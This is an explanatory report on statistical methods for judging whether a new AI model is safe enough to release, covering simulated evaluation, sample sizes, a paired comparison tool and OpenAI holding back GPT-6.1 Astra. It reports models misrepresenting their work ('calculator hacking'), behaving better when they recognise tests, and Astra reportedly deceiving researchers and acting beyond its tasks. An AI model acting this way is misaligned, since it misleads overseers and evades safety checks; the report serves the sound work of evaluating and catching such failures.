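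The forecasts of actual rates were less convincing. Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat a simple forecast of no change. It did not (p = 0.66), partly because many rates barely changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. A developer can reduce that problem by running the incumbent through the same simulation, because errors that affect both models equally mostly cancel.

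Simulation also reduces a bias that pairing cannot remove. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues had a language model classify transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If the candidate recognises tests better than the incumbent does, its measured unsafe rate may be lower even if it is no safer in use.

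But rare failures require very large samples. Suppose a fault occurs 50 times per 100,000 responses and the developer wants to rule out a 50% increase. If the two models rarely fail on the same conversations, a fixed-size test with 5% error limits needs about 170,000 conversations. If the fault occurs only 5 times per 100,000 responses, the test needs about 1.7 million. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

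### A ready-made comparison tool

Developers can already buy or download software for paired comparisons. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* describes a tool that applies McNemar's exact test, following Kübler and colleagues, and returns one of four verdicts:

- **PASS:** no evidence of a meaningful loss.
- **WARN:** a statistically significant loss below the chosen threshold.
- **BLOCK:** a significant loss above the threshold.
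- **INCONCLUSIVE:** too little data to detect a loss of the chosen size.

The default threshold is 5 percentage points, so a candidate that is one point less safe would almost never cause a BLOCK. A developer can lower the threshold to one point, but a candidate exactly one point less safe would still get a BLOCK only about half the time, however large the test, because its measured loss is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold. The rest of the time, a large test would return WARN. A developer who wants to limit false releases should therefore treat every verdict except PASS as a hold, which the tool's strict mode makes easy to automate.

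A PASS has the same weakness as any rule that passes a checkpoint when no harm is detected. The INCONCLUSIVE verdict reduces this problem by flagging tests that are too small, but NVIDIA's guidance on sample size appears optimistic. It gives 28% as the smallest effect that ten flips can detect with 80% probability. If the effect is the rise in the harmful share of flips above one half, the usual formula for a one-sided 5% test gives about 39%. In the running example, the harmful share at the margin is 75%, a rise of 25 points. By NVIDIA's figures, 12 or 13 flips would be enough to detect this rise, but the usual formula requires about 23, or roughly 1,130 prompts.

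### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been expected to release in October. The company confirmed that the model had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

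Those accounts show that a developer will sometimes hold back a nearly finished model, but not that it applied a non-inferiority rule. A "bar" may be an absolute standard, such as a maximum rate of deception, or a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. A candidate can pass either test and fail the other. To check the decision statistically, an outsider would need both models' rates on the same tasks, the number of tasks and the rule OpenAI set beforehand.

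A hold needs less statistical support than a release, though, because under a non-inferiority rule OpenAI did not have to prove that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse. If the hold was a mistake, it delayed a product. The same evidence would matter more for the models OpenAI did release, because a mistake there reaches users.
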